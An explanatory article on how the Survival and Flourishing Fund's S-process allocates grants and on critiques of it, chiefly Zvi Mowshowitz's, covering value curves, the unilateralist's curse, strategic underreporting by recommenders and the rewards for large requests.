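# Critiques of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

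## How the S-process turns estimates into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic organisation that recommends grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, many of them focused on risks from artificial intelligence. SFF describes itself in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* as a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide where to send their own money. The grants since 2019 total about $152 million, according to figures from the fund's home page cited in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*.

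The main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists three funders for the second half of 2021, but Tallinn was the only one in 2024 and 2025. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, helps run SFF. He also founded Survival and Flourishing Corporation, which maintains the fund's software, and Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch* lists him as the company's part-time director since 2023. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, told Austin Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he built the S-process in collaboration with SFF, and that a board of three, including Critch, manages the fund.

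"S-process" is short for "simulation process". A few invited evaluators, called recommenders, enter numerical estimates of how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant organisation. The funder enters similar estimates about the recommenders. Software then calculates which grants would result from any sum the funder might give. SFF designed the method to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a recommender several times, argues that the process rewards applicants for presentation, while Habryka defends the mechanism but objects to how SFF administers it.

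SFF publishes a short description of the method with each set of results. Much of the working detail, such as what recommenders type into the software, comes from Mowshowitz's long account of the round in the second half of 2021. He was a recommender in that round and again in 2024 and 2025. SFF has changed parts of the process since he wrote the account.

### Entering a round

An organisation applies through a single rolling form, which also requests a speculation grant. SFF's "speculators", trusted people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve this faster grant before the main round. For 2026, SFF guaranteed a place in the round only to applicants who had received a speculation grant by two weeks after the application deadline. A recommender could add other applications by hand, which SFF describes as rare. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation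 grant, but this figure does not show how many applications the speculators turned down.

If the main round later recommends more than an organisation's speculation grant, SFF deducts that grant and the organisation gets the difference. If the round recommends less, the organisation keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) has examples of both. The AI Futures Project had received $95,000 towards a recommendation that eventually reached $2,035,000. The Secure AI Project had a speculation grant of $520,000, and the round then recommended only $383,000.

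According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn chose the recommenders in 2021 by asking candidates he thought would do the job well whether they wanted to take part. He then selected the final group using some rules of thumb (a variety of outlooks, a mix of experienced recommenders and newcomers) and an element of chance. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives less detail, stating only that SFF draws up a list of candidates with the funders and invites people from it. Recommenders remain anonymous by default, though nine of the twelve in 2025 agreed to be named.

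Since 2024 SFF has divided the recommenders into tracks, which are separate panels with their own budgets and themes. The Main Track has six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The Freedom Track looks for work against concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for uses of AI that empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag an application for one of these two themed tracks, but recommenders on every track may fund any eligible application.

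At the first meeting of the 2021 round, the recommenders voted on the conflicts of interest each had declared. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and could not fund it. Other recommenders still could, which limited the harm to the applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, and believed that Lightcone lost a fair amount of money as a result.

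### Value curves and meetings

Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at an organisation, given what the organisation has already received. These estimates form a value curve, which SFF calls a "marginal utility function". The curve slopes downward because an organisation presumably spends its first money on what it needs most.

In 2021 the software gave recommenders three settings for each curve. The first-dollar value fixed its height at zero funding. The last useful dollar fixed the amount beyond which the recommender thought more money would do no good, so that the curve reached zero there. Concavity controlled the bend between those two points. By default the software drew a straight line. For a first-dollar value *v* and a last useful dollar *L*, the value of the next dollar after *x* dollars of funding is then

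*v* × (1 − *x*/*L*).

For an organisation with a first-dollar value of 8 and a last useful dollar of $200,000, the value of the next dollar is 8 with no funding, 4 with $100,000 and zero with $200,000. A recommender who thought the organisation needed nearly all of that money could raise the concavity, which kept the curve high for longer and made it fall steeply near the end.

Mowshowitz wrote that SFF planned to start accepting any decreasing curve, so the three settings may no longer exist in that form. But SFF still says recommenders specify marginal utility functions for each application and adjust them in discussion.

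The 2021 list included a "hold" option, which meant keeping the money for future rounds. Recommenders gave it a value curve, as they did for each applicant. Once a recommender valued hold above every remaining use, further money assigned to that recommender went back to the funders. Mowshowitz thought that any one of the six recommenders, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it because there were too few places they considered worth funding. With their six lists combined, the group came close to spending everything.

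Recommenders can keep revising their curves into the last meeting. The 2021 round had four meetings, one of them optional, and each lasted hours. Recommenders also held private discussions and calls with applicants. The group voted on which topics to discuss, and the software flagged the organisations they disagreed about. Near the end, recommenders worked only on estimates that might still change a grant. They locked their figures late in the final meeting, and the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets the same deadline. It also requires recommenders to skim every application that has a speculation grant, but lets them choose which to evaluate fully.

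### The funder's weights and the simulation

The funder similarly evaluates the recommenders. According to SFF, the funder specifies a utility function for deferring to each recommender, which determines how much money each one directs. In 2021 the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, or about three times as much counting money returned through hold. Recommenders do not know their share when they draw their curves, so their estimates need to make sense well beyond the first few grants they would like to make, as Habryka stressed to Chen.

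Under the rule Mowshowitz described, the software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 to whichever organisation that recommender values most at that moment. An organisation's position on every recommender's curve depends on its total funding so far, whoever supplied it, so a gift from one recommender also moves the organisation down all the others' curves.

In a small example, recommenders A and B each have $60,000 and give it away in turns of $10,000, with A going first. Three organisations, X, Y and Z, have applied. All the curves are straight lines that reach zero at $100,000. A's first-dollar values are 10 for X, 4.5 for Y and 0 for Z. B's are 5 for X, 0 for Y and 4 for Z.

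| Turn | A's values | A gives to | B's values | B gives to | Totals after both turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X 10, Y 4.5 | X | X 4.5, Z 4 | X | X $20,000 |
| 2 | X 8, Y 4.5 | X | X 3.5, Z 4 | Z | X $30,000, Z $10,000 |
| 3 | X 7, Y 4.5 | X | X 3, Z 3.6 | Z | X $40,000, Z $20,000 |
| 4 | X 6, Y 4.5 | X | X 2.5, Z 3.2 | Z | X $50,000, Z $30,000 |
| 5 | X 5, Y 4.5 | X | X 2, Z 2.8 | Z | X $60,000, Z $40,000 |
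| 6 | X 4, Y 4.5 | Y | X 2, Z 2.4 | Z | X $60,000, Y $10,000, Z $50,000 |

X ends with $60,000, Y with $10,000 and Z with $50,000. Shrinking the turns to $1,000 changes each total by at most about $1,000.

Z receives almost as much as X even though A rates it at zero, because A's curves determine only where money goes on A's turns. A also helps Z indirectly by paying for most of X. B initially prefers X to Z, and if B's $60,000 were the only money in the round, B would give $40,000 to X and $20,000 to Z. Since A funds most of X, B gives more to Z instead. A recommender's final grants can therefore differ from their stated favourites, since others may already have funded those favourites.

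The software also doesn't compare A's numbers with B's. If B multiplied every estimate by ten, B would make the same choices in the same order. Whether an organisation gets a recommender's money depends on that recommender's cutoff, which is the marginal value at which the money runs out. In the example, A's cutoff is about 4 and B's is about 2, each on the recommender's own scale. If B had more money to allocate, B's cutoff would fall and the money would also go to uses that B considers weaker.

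Before committing any money, the funder can run the simulation with different sums and weights. Habryka told Chen that the funder uses a final slider to choose how much to give, perhaps nothing or perhaps $3 million, and sees which grants each extra million would produce. He thinks this last step reassures the funder and also acts as a check on the recommenders. A recommender might rank a strong organisation low, expecting a colleague to fund it. A funder who reads the reasoning and suspects this can send less money through that recommender.

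SFF says that the funder makes the final decision. In the 2025 round the funder could make "some final adjustments" to the simulated amounts, and SFF adds that funders remain free to make grants that the process as a whole did not endorse. Some recommendations may not result in grants because Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete. The published list includes money routed through a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated panel member whose curves are the average of everyone's. An asterisk marks any grant that a recommender publicly disendorses.

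### The size of the rounds

The sums are now several times larger than when Mowshowitz wrote. The table's figures up to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from its announcements of those rounds.

| Round | SFF's advance estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $9–10 million | $9.76 million |
| 2021, second half | $8–12 million | $9.61 million |
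| 2022, first half | $5–10 million | $8.06 million |
| 2022, second half | $8 million | $10 million |
| 2023, first half | $10 million | $21 million |
| 2023, second half | $9–21 million | $21.29 million |
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.92 million |
| 2026 | $20–40 million | (estimate only) |

The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Habryka helped to start. The table leaves out some of SFF's other giving, such as a $4.1 million round for computer hardware safeguards in 2024.

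Six recommenders directed the $9.6 million in the second half of 2021. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) records twelve recommenders for 2024, and there were twelve again in 2025. Ignoring the share that went through the synthetic mean recommender, the average per recommender was roughly $1.6 million in both 2021 and 2024 and about $2.9 million in 2025.

From the second half of 2022 to 2025, every grant total exceeded the top of SFF's estimate, which is easy for a funder who settles the amount after seeing the results. Two panels also fell outside their estimates in 2025. SFF expected the three Freedom Track recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the $14.97 million directed by the six on the Main Track. The Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, just below its own $2–4 million estimate. SFF gives these totals by panel,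 not by person, so an outsider cannot tell how Tallinn weighted individual recommenders.

In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, under which the funder pays only as the organisation raises money from other donors, at a rate the organisation picks. Applicants who accepted these terms got a boost in the simulation because the algorithm counted the effect of the outside money they would have to raise. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million the round recommended. The remaining $0.59 million in the 2025 total consists of speculation grants larger than the round's eventual recommendations.

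For 2026, SFF kept the same three panels, with $14–28 million between them, and added three separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each new round has its own recommenders, but Tallinn remains the funder throughout.

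## Funding what one recommender wants most

SFF warns in its results that the process favours projects at least one recommender is excited about, so the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. The warning appears in the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) and in the results for 2024 and 2025. Critch has also explained the process in YouTube videos, as Habryka mentioned to Chen, but neither Critch nor Tallinn appears to have replied publicly to Mowshowitz's criticisms.

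### The case for backing one enthusiast

A committee that ranks projects by average score tends to pass over unusual ones. Suppose one of six recommenders values an unusual project at 9 and the other five value it at 0, while all six value a conventional project at 3. The averages are 1.5 and 3, so the committee funds the conventional project first and may never fund the unusual one. Under the S-process, the recommender who favors the unusual project can fund it from their share of the money, whatever the other five think.

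Requiring agreement also leaves more good projects unfunded when they are hard to recognise. If each of six recommenders independently has a 30% chance of seeing that a project deserves money, there is an 88% chance that at least one sees it, but only a 7% chance that four or more do. In the second round of 2021, Mowshowitz encouraged an application from Emergent Ventures India, which gives grants to promising individuals and whose organisers were outside the circles SFF usually funds. It received $115,000.

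The design also limits the damage from conflicts of interest. In 2025 Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sat on the Main Track. Under the rules Mowshowitz described, neither could have funded MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, mostly as a matching pledge, with $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track.

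SFF also describes the process as a way for funders to learn about projects and opinions. Tallinn can override the result, so he never has to make a grant just because a recommender is enthusiastic about it.

The published results show roughly how often only part of the panel supported a recipient. These counts treat each entry in SFF's 2024 and 2025 lists as one recipient.

| Source of the money | 2024 | 2025 |
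|---|---|---|
| Main Track only | 23 | 11 |
| Freedom Track only | 22 | 19 |
| Fairness Track only | 9 | 3 |
| Two tracks | 20 | 46 |
| All three tracks | 3 | 9 |
| Synthetic mean recommender only | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 88 |

The first three rows include recipients that also got money from the synthetic mean recommender. In 2024, 54 of the 80 recipients got money from only one track, compared with 33 of 88 in 2025. The tracks had different themes, so they would probably have funded some different recipients even if the recommenders agreed about quality. Each track also has several members, so these figures don't show how many grants depended on one person.

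### The people who decide

The design protects unusual projects only if the recommenders think differently, since those who think alike will tend to pass over the same projects. Tallinn helps choose the recommenders. In 2021 Mowshowitz found the group capable and conscientious but fairly uniform in outlook. Most of the others reasoned like effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good, and they broadly supported its organisations. Only one shared many of his doubts about the movement. By his count, most of the money went to organisations that carried the movement's branding.

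Recommenders can stay anonymous, and SFF publishes no biographies of those who agree to be named. Two of the six were anonymous in the first half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Three of six were anonymous in the second half of that year, six of twelve in 2024 and three of twelve in 2025. The named recommenders have included the AI researchers Katja Grace and Beth Barnes, the blogger Scott Alexander, and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Some run organisations that SFF funds. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was a recommender in the second half of 2021, when Lightcone received $880,000 from two of the round's funders.

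Adding panels with other interests has changed who gets money. In 2024 the Fairness Track supported nine organisations that neither of the other tracks funded, including research groups at Brown University and the University of Rhode Island. The list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shows no speculation grant for eight of the nine, so recommenders presumably added them to the round by hand. For its 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, SFF promised to choose recommenders with expertise in each subject.

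SFF also encourages past applicants to reapply because recommenders change from round to round, but some return. Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served on the three-person Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025, and Irene Solaiman served on the Fairness Track in both years.

### The unilateralist's curse

The arithmetic that favours overlooked projects applies equally to harmful ones. If each of six recommenders independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 47%, while the chance that at least four do is about 0.1%. With twelve recommenders, the chance that at least one does rises to 72%.

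Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, only one of them has to think it worthwhile for it to happen, so the person who most overestimates its value effectively decides. A harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows. Recommenders who share information and outlooks will make fewer independent mistakes, but also fewer independent discoveries.

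Mowshowitz has some sympathy for letting people act alone, since he thinks society usually errs towards forbidding things, but he considered the S-process an extreme case. Six people were distributing millions of dollars, and one of them could easily get a project funded even if the group as a whole thought it very harmful. He thought money was so plentiful in 2021 that an applicant mostly had to persuade one recommender that a grant was better than doing nothing.

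The software barely distinguished between a recommender who thought a project "isn't that great" and one who thought it "actively terrible". Neither would allocate money to it, and the lowest value either could enter was zero, which had no effect on anyone else's curve. The software also had no sound way to weigh one recommender's objection against another's enthusiasm, because each recommender used their own scale.

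Discussion did prevent some grants. Some recommenders initially wanted to fund several organisations that others believed were harmful, and many of those organisations received nothing. Mowshowitz also mentions an "ultimatum" that recommenders could have used in an extreme case. He does not explain how it worked, but believes someone would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to receive money.

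Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative values and showing them prominently to the rest of the group. The others would then decide how to respond, distinguishing between being persuaded by an argument and deferring to a colleague who still disagreed with them. This is weaker than having the software subtract the negative values automatically, which would let one recommender block any grant by entering a large enough number. He had looked for a mathematical solution, but every version he came up with gave recommenders bad incentives.

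The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not specify whether a value curve can fall below zero. Its results for 2024 and 2025 and its guidance for 2026 do not mention negative values.

### From vetoes to asterisks

SFF's early rounds gave recommenders a form of veto. A summary of the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* lists veto power among that round's features. When the round in the second half of 2021 began, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list, but the organisation would still get its money.

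The recommenders unanimously gave up the power to veto grants. Mowshowitz worried that if he could veto a grant and chose not to, people would read his silence as approval. He would have felt obliged to veto one grant that went through and two others that nearly did. Each veto would have hidden a real grant from the public. Without vetoes, SFF could publish the grants without anyone appearing to endorse them all. But as a result, the 2021 list contains no sign of his objection, which outsiders know about only because he wrote about it.

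By the first half of 2022, recommenders could publicly disendorse a grant, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. The grant stays on SFF's published list with an asterisk, and SFF does not name the objector or give a reason.

Recommenders have rarely disendorsed grants. In 2024 two of them disendorsed a $119,000 grant, all from the Freedom Track, to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. In 2025 two or more recommenders disendorsed $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, and one disendorsed $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology. Disendorsed grants carry an asterisk as a warning to readers and other donors, but this does not reduce the grant.

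### The AI Objectives Institute and the average recommender

The 2021 grant that Mowshowitz would have vetoed was $485,000 from Tallinn to the AI Objectives Institute. He thought some of the institute's research on making AI systems do what people actually want was worthwhile, but he objected to its wider agenda, which he associated with people whose main worry is that AI will be too capitalist or insufficiently democratic. The institute was the only organisation funded in that round that he considered actively harmful. Some other recommenders had a milder concern that AI safety would become linked with this kind of politics.

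Three years later the institute received $538,000. The Fairness Track gave it $419,000, while the Main Track and the Freedom Track, on which Mowshowitz sat, gave it nothing. The synthetic mean recommender gave the remaining $119,000, the most it gave anyone that year, out of $1.69 million in total.

A recommender who represents average opinion gave its largest grant to an organisation that two of the three tracks did not fund. This could have happened if a few Fairness Track recommenders entered very high values. Some people on the other tracks may also have liked the institute, but less than the last organisation they could afford, and any with a conflict of interest could not have funded it. The list has no asterisk beside the institute's name, so nobody, including Mowshowitz, publicly disendorsed the grant. He may have changed his mind about the institute or chosen not to use the option.

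If zero is the lowest value recommenders can enter, the average doesn't distinguish objection from indifference. Suppose one of twelve recommenders values an organisation's first dollar at 12 and the other eleven enter 0. The average is 1, whether those eleven consider the organisation useless or dangerous. If five of them could enter −3 instead, the average would fall to −0.25 and the synthetic mean recommender would give nothing. Ovelle Bio is a clearer case than the AI Objectives Institute, because at least two of the twelve recommenders in 2025 publicly objected to funding it. The synthetic mean recommender still gave it $108,000.

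A plain average also gives more influence to recommenders who write larger numbers. In the earlier example with recommenders A and B, the average first-dollar values are 7.5 for X, 2.25 for Y and 2 for Z. If B multiplies every estimate by ten, B's own grants stay the same, but the averages become 30, 2.25 and 20, and Z moves from last to second. SFF described the 2024 version as an equally weighted average of the recommenders' curves. For 2025 it described an average weighted to give each recommender equal influence, which suggests that it now corrects for differences in scale.

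The synthetic mean recommender directed $3.58 million in 2025, about 10% of the recommended total, up from 9% the year before. Its largest grant, $676,000, went to FAR AI, an AI safety research group that also received smaller amounts from all three tracks. FAR AI had agreed to raise four outside dollars for each dollar of its matching pledge, and the boost for such terms probably helped. The AI Objectives Institute does not appear in the 2025 results, but SFF does not list unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether the institute applied.

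### Hiding an interest in a popular organisation

Because any recommender can fund a project alone, each has a reason to let others pay for the projects they agree on. In the earlier example, A and B each had $60,000 and both rated X highest. If B hides this by entering zero for X, all of B's money goes to Z. A then has to fund all of X and has nothing left for Y.

| What the recommenders enter | X receives | Y receives | Z receives |
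|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| B hides an interest in X | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| A hides an interest in X | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Both hide an interest in X | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

If B hides the interest, the outcome is about 5% more valuable by B's true curves than if B is honest. A would gain about 10% by doing the same while B stayed honest. If both do it, their shared favourite gets no funding, and each ends up with less than half the value that honesty would have produced.

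The temptation is greater for a recommender who thinks a colleague's next choice is harmful. B could stop Y by leaving A to pay for X. Mowshowitz noticed such opportunities throughout the 2021 round and found them most tempting in this situation, but he believed everyone had resisted them. A recommender who behaved too selfishly risked directing less money and losing the chance to serve again.

Mowshowitz suggested that SFF first fund any organisation that most recommenders would support if each had the whole budget to give away. Recommenders would then not need to worry about whether a shared favourite would be funded, or lose influence by paying for it. If five of six recommenders openly supported X, the sixth could not avoid sharing the cost by staying silent. The rule would help less when support is narrow. If A and B were the only recommenders, B's silence would leave X without a majority,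 and A would again have to pay for it alone. SFF has not mentioned such a rule in its announcements since then.

Habryka told Chen that the funder's final check is the safeguard against this. In the example, if Tallinn suspects B and moves $10,000 of B's budget to A, then X receives $60,000, Y $10,000 and Z $50,000, the same amounts as if B had been honest.

But Tallinn would have to recognise that B's zero was insincere, when B might just have a low opinion of X. A recommender's written reasoning and comments in meetings could reveal this, especially if the recommender praised an organisation and then entered a low value for it. A careful recommender would be much harder to catch. Outsiders cannot tell whether Tallinn has ever reduced someone's share for this reason.

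## How value curves and hurried evaluation reward presentation

Applicants can influence the estimates too, even when every recommender is sincere. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz listed ten things an organisation should do if it wanted money. The first was to apply, since applying took little effort and the average grant was large. Others included asking for a lot of money, making a credible case for spending it, telling a familiar story about impact, and knowing insiders, but not so closely that they had to recuse themselves. He also advised avoiding obvious risks of harm and not being caught lying.

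Mowshowitz was describing what worked, and he stressed that no one, including him, wanted applicants to behave this way. He published the list because insiders already knew most of it, and keeping quiet would have increased their advantage.

### The advantage of a large request

If only one recommender funds an organisation, the money stops where the default straight-line curve, with first-dollar value *v* and last useful dollar *L*, falls to that recommender's cutoff *c*. The size of the grant is then:

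*x* = *L* × (1 − *c*/*v*).

If the cutoff is half the first-dollar value, an organisation with a last useful dollar of $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though the recommender values its first dollar no more than before.

Mowshowitz gave the example of an organisation that needs exactly $200,000. If a recommender entered that figure as the last useful dollar, the organisation would get less than it needed, even with high concavity. If it had some story about what it would do with more, such as not having to raise money next year, the recommender could enter $400,000, and the organisation would probably get at least $200,000 and often much more. A recommender could also bend the curve sharply to produce a chosen amount, but Mowshowitz considered this a hack, and rather dishonest if the curves were meant as real estimates.

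When the budget is fixed, any extra money one applicant gets comes from the others. Suppose a recommender has $600,000 for six organisations. Each has a first-dollar value of 10 and can usefully spend up to $200,000, but some convince the recommender that they could use $400,000.

| Organisations claiming $400,000 | Each of these gets | Each of the others gets | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100,000 | 5 |
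| One | $171,000 | $86,000 | 5.7 |
| Five | $109,000 | $55,000 | 7.3 |
| All six | $100,000 | – | 7.5 |

Once everyone exaggerates, nobody gains, but an organisation that stays modest while the others exaggerate loses almost half its grant.

Mowshowitz was excited about the work of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group that applied late in 2021, and later regretted not giving it more. He blamed the default curves and the modest size of Topos's request. But he estimated the last useful dollar himself and could have set it above the request, so the case is better evidence that a request can anchor an experienced recommender than that the software forced the result.

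Topos has done well since. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $213,000 for it, all from Mowshowitz's Freedom Track. The same track supplied $211,000 of Topos's $220,000 in 2025. In 2026 Topos received $643,000, of which $418,000 was a matching pledge.

SFF has also changed the software. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, reports that recommenders could now build a curve from several straight segments, which is close to the planned option of entering any decreasing curve. A recommender who thinks $100,000 is the right amount for an organisation can now place a high value on the first $100,000 and almost none on anything beyond it, whether the organisation requests $100,000 or $500,000. Under the old default, if the recommender took both requests at face value and used the same first-dollar value and cutoff, the larger request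 would have produced five times as much funding.

By 2024, applicants had adapted to the incentives Mowshowitz had described. Many asked for far more than their organisation had ever spent, and told the kind of story he had said would work. He revised his estimates to correct for this, favouring modest requests and marking down organisations that planned to grow faster than seemed wise. At least one recommender, then, definitely counted a large request against an applicant. Mowshowitz still guessed that asking for somewhat more helped on average, though much less than in 2021.

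Large grants can also change the organisations that receive them. Mowshowitz worried that a charity with more money than it needs will feel obliged to spend it, because a record of raising and spending money helps to raise more. It then has good reason to expand rather than stay small or close once its work is done. In 2021 the recommenders told a few recipients not to hurry, but he did not know whether this would help.

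### Familiar stories and familiar people

Applications were easier to approve if they gave a conventional account of impact. Mowshowitz gave the example of an organisation that promises AI policy papers explaining that safe behaviour is good but costly. Recommenders tended to accept that such papers would have some effect, and they reacted similarly to general promises to gain influence, raise more money or pass grants on to others. Mowshowitz expected little from most of these papers and thought that relying on these familiar categories favoured activities that effective altruists already funded.

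Applicants also needed to look competent. Even vague doubts about a group's ability to carry out its plans could do it considerable harm. This favours organisations with small, concrete successes over those attempting something that will probably fail but would matter enormously if it worked. In 2024 Mowshowitz still found it hard to get people to back abstract mathematics or ambitious policy work, especially when organisations must justify themselves again each time they seek money.

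But a familiar story did not guarantee a grant. The 2021 applicants that proposed to prevent nuclear war by raising awareness got nothing. Two others wanted to persuade company founders or wealthy heirs to give money away. Mowshowitz disliked both proposals on principle and was troubled that most of his colleagues didn't share his discomfort, but the group rejected them after estimating the returns.

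Applicants with personal connections were more likely to hear about SFF and to know what recommenders looked for. A recommender who knew the applicants, or trusted someone who did, could skip hours of checking. People with a recognised place in effective altruism also got the benefit of the doubt. Mowshowitz noticed that much of the support for Ought, an organisation building AI research assistants, seemed to come from people who knew its staff. He did not know them and initially thought Ought was doing harm, but the disagreement persuaded him to stop opposing the grant.

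Some of this is reasonable, because a trusted colleague's opinion is evidence, but an equally good outsider cannot supply that evidence. Mowshowitz said emphatically that the 2024 process had a problem with insiders and outsiders. He tried to correct for it but doubted that he had done enough.

The process does protect Tallinn from some personal lobbying. According to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Mowshowitz's guide for donors, Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could truthfully tell people the decisions were out of his hands. He could then talk to them without constantly wondering whether they were after his money. The recommenders take on some of that burden instead.

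### Too little time to investigate

Recommenders rely so heavily on reputation partly because they have little time to investigate applicants. In 2021 they investigated only some of them, and usually one person spent a few hours on each. Mowshowitz thought remarkably little work had gone into deciding to give several organisations six- or seven-figure grants. He suspected that he had wrongly rejected one applicant, PrivateARPA, because he had relied on other people's impressions, but his notes on it hadn't saved, so he couldn't check.

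By 2024, the workload had grown to well over 100 applications per recommender, with about $1 million depending on each recommender's evaluations. Mowshowitz compared the job to blitz chess. He read most applications once, looked at selected links and decided the organisation was unlikely to reach his bar. He checked the more promising ones further and sometimes held a call of 30 to 60 minutes. Spending even one hour on each of 100 applications would take two and a half working weeks.

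He was most confident when he had a single signal that was hard to fake, such as an accomplishment he could verify himself or a trusted person working on the project or vouching for it. The tracks made it harder to share the work, since he could compare notes with only two other recommenders. But the speculation grant requirement had removed many weak applications before he saw them.

The synthetic mean recommender adds to recommenders' work because it uses their estimates even for organisations they would never fund themselves. Mowshowitz therefore entered values for organisations he had barely studied.

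Mowshowitz reported the same shortage of time after the 2025 round. Although he had worked well beyond the required hours in both years, he wrote that it was impossible to seriously investigate every promising application and that he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. SFF cites this shortage in the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* as its reason for requiring no more than a skim.

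In 2021 Mowshowitz proposed hiring assistants to investigate every organisation before the recommenders started. The assistants would also put the information into a consistent form, answer questions and check the recommenders' notes for mistakes. His main worry was that decisions would lean further towards whatever an assistant could easily assess, but he expected the extra depth to be worth it. In 2024 he used the AI model Claude for help, which saved some time but did not solve the problem.

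### ALLFED and the cost of publishing a number

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) looks for cheap ways to keep people fed after a nuclear war or a similar catastrophe. When it applied in 2021, some recommenders doubted that it could grow, that its technical ideas would work, or that its founders were still the right people to lead the field they had started. The discussion also turned to its honesty because of how it had calculated the yearly chance of nuclear war.

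As Mowshowitz described the complaint, ALLFED averaged a range of survey estimates and used that average for every year. This is a mistake because each year without a war makes the higher estimates less credible. If the yearly chance of war is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average is 3%. The probability of 20 years without war is 82% if the yearly chance is 1%, but 36% if it is 5%. After 20 peaceful years, the probability that the 5% estimate is correct falls from 50% to about 30%, and the average yearly chance falls to 2.2%.

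The critics' main objection was that ALLFED had left the error in place after someone pointed it out. ALLFED first replied that it hadn't made a mistake. It said it had used a fault tree, a model of the chain of events through which a false alarm could lead to war. The model already accounted for steps that had never occurred, it argued, so adjusting the final figure for the years of peace would count the same evidence twice. The model also covered only accidental war between the United States and Russia, leaving out deliberate attacks and any war involving China. ALLFED added that its conclusion would hold even if the probability were much lower.

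ALLFED changed its figures after its co-founder Dave Denkenberger spent several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz. It adjusted the model for the peaceful years since its data ended and lowered the yearly probability further for future years. To avoid overclaiming, it added nothing for the other kinds of war. It still found its work highly competitive with AI safety. Mowshowitz was satisfied with the correction and concluded that ALLFED had not understood the error and had not acted in bad faith.

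Even before the correction, he had imposed only a moderate penalty. His own calculation showed that ALLFED was a good investment without relying on ALLFED's figures, and the group broadly agreed to fund it, though he thought the dispute probably affected the amount. He saw the complaint as insiders selectively demanding rigour from an outsider. He expected to find errors as bad or worse in analyses by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, two prominent organisations that advise donors, and doubted that they would be eager to correct them. He also thought ALLFED was in a difficult position, because lowering the estimate would have looked like admitting that it had inflated its impact.

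In that comparison, Mowshowitz is predicting what an equally strict review of insiders would find, but he did not carry one out. The critics were right about the statistics as he described them, and it is reasonable to trust an organisation less if it leaves a known error in place. But his account also shows that applicants have an incentive to avoid checkable claims. Nobody could have objected to ALLFED's calculation if ALLFED had never published it, and applicants with vaguer claims gave recommenders nothing comparable to check.

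ALLFED remained eligible for later grants. Its recommended grant was $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025, when it kept a larger speculation grant of $40,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $673,000 for ALLFED in 2026, including a $92,000 matching pledge.

### What the estimates mean

A recommender's figures look more precise than they are. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates of impact should differ between organisations by factors of ten or a hundred. In 2021 nobody entered differences that large, and the figures worked mostly as rankings on each recommender's own scale.

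The software uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to allocate and believes that organisation P is a hundred times as valuable as organisation Q. Each could use the full $200,000, and the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line to zero at that amount. If the recommender enters first-dollar values of 100 for P and 1 for Q, P gets about $198,000 and Q about $2,000. If the recommender enters 10 and 5 to seem reasonable, P gets about $133,000 and Q about $67,000. The ranking is the same, but compressing the scale moves about $65,000 to an organisation the recommender considers far weaker.

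Outsiders cannot check for this from the published results, which leave out the curves and the reasons for each grant. The results list the recipient, the amount and a purpose, usually "general support", and in 2024 and 2025 they also split the amount by track. Someone reading the entry for a $500,000 grant cannot tell whether a recommender studied the organisation for days or trusted a friend's opinion.

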